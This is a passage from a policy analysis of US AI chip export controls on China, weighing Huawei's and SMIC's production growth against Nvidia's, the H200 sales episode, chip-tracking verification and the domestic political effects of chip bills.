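China's chip industry has grown quickly under the controls. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that a newer chip would go on sale in 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that the controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production. The correlation does not show how much Huawei would have produced without the controls.

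The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) and several Epoch AI publications, including *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally | Press reports and estimates | Epoch AI |
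| Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 | Press report | Tom's Hardware |
| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest | Estimate, November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei will earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026 | Projection from orders | Tom's Hardware |
| Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 | Forecast | Epoch AI |
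| Huawei's capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027 | Estimate for 2025, forecast for 2027 | *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* |

Huawei can sell far more chips each year and still fall further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia is growing too. Critics of export controls tend to cite Huawei's growth, while supporters cite the widening gap. Both matter for safety, because a lead depends on the gap, but a country's ability to train one dangerous model depends on how many chips it has, regardless of how many Nvidia sells elsewhere.

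Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, to limit Huawei's production in the near term. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is trying to expand its most advanced production fivefold over two years, although many of its chips have defects. The MATCH Act is meant to limit this kind of expansion, so its supporters can fairly argue that controls on chips and on chipmaking machines belong together.

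The H200 decision partly tests what would happen if Washington relaxed the rules. After Trump allowed the sales, Beijing held up most of them, and Trump said the Chinese government had refused because "they want to develop their own". Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that covered all 600,000, the price would be only $4,000 a chip, so Nvidia must have sold many of them at other times or not at all, or the count is too high.

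Selling H200s did not persuade Beijing to give up on Chinese chips. Critics of the controls can answer that the sales came after three years of restrictions, and that a country that has already lost its supply once has good reason to build its own. The episode shows that relaxing controls may come too late to undo their effects, but not what China would have done if the United States had never imposed them.

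A successful Chinese chip industry would also make an agreement harder to verify. Plans to track every advanced chip depend on a few companies making nearly all of them, and Ansari warns that the period in which this remains true is getting shorter. If the controls speed up Chinese production, they could undermine the verification that some of their supporters hope for.

### Competition, trust and political attention

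Critics also argue that a shortage of computing power pushes Chinese developers to improve. A Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) said that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to use limited compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that the controls raised costs and uncertainty, and that Chinese companies responded with more efficient models and software. Many of those models are open, so American developers can learn from them too.

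The history of export controls gives supporters little reason to expect that chip controls will hold China back for decades. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology. But modern AI chips are harder to make than most Cold War goods, and a delay of a few years could still matter if governments used it well. For the American side, the paper cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the chip controls.

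The damage to trust is easier to see. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures after the United States tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026. Yet the controls have not prevented talks. Trump said he had discussed AI guardrails with Xi Jinping in May, and American officials had said before that meeting that they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI.

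Supporters can also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, as Shavit suggested. Beijing has refused most H200s, which makes that offer less attractive, but the United States could still offer Blackwell chips.

The hardest claim to test is that chip bills take political attention away from domestic safety. The FRONTIER Act went to different committees, so dropping the chip bills would not have freed a hearing for it. But advocacy groups' staff could have worked on domestic rules instead. Members of Congress might also vote for a chip ban and feel that they had dealt with AI, though at least one member, Ted Lieu, worked on both kinds of bill.
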